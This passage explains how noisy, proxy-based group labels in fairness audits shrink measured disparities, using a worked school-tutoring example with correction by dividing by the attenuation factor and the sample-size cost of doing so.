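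Many auditors instead infer group membership from names, photographs or addresses. The outside audit of LinkedIn did this and lists the noise in its labels as a limitation. Suppose the school labels students by neighbourhood, and the label is right for 80% of each group. Of the 4,400 students labelled B, 1,200 belong to A, and of the 5,600 labelled A, 800 belong to B. If every tutoring place goes to A, the true tutoring rates are 33.3% for A and 0% for B, but the rates for the labelled groups are 28.6% and 9.1%. The measured gap in tutoring effects also shrinks, from 9.2 points to 5.4.

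Both measured gaps are 58% of their true size, so an auditor who knows the error rates can correct them by dividing by 0.58. This works only if the errors are unrelated to tutoring and its effects within each group. It would fail if, for example, the students in A who live in B's neighbourhood also get less tutoring than the rest of A. The correction also magnifies the noise, so the auditor needs nearly three times as many students to measure a gap as precisely as with true labels.
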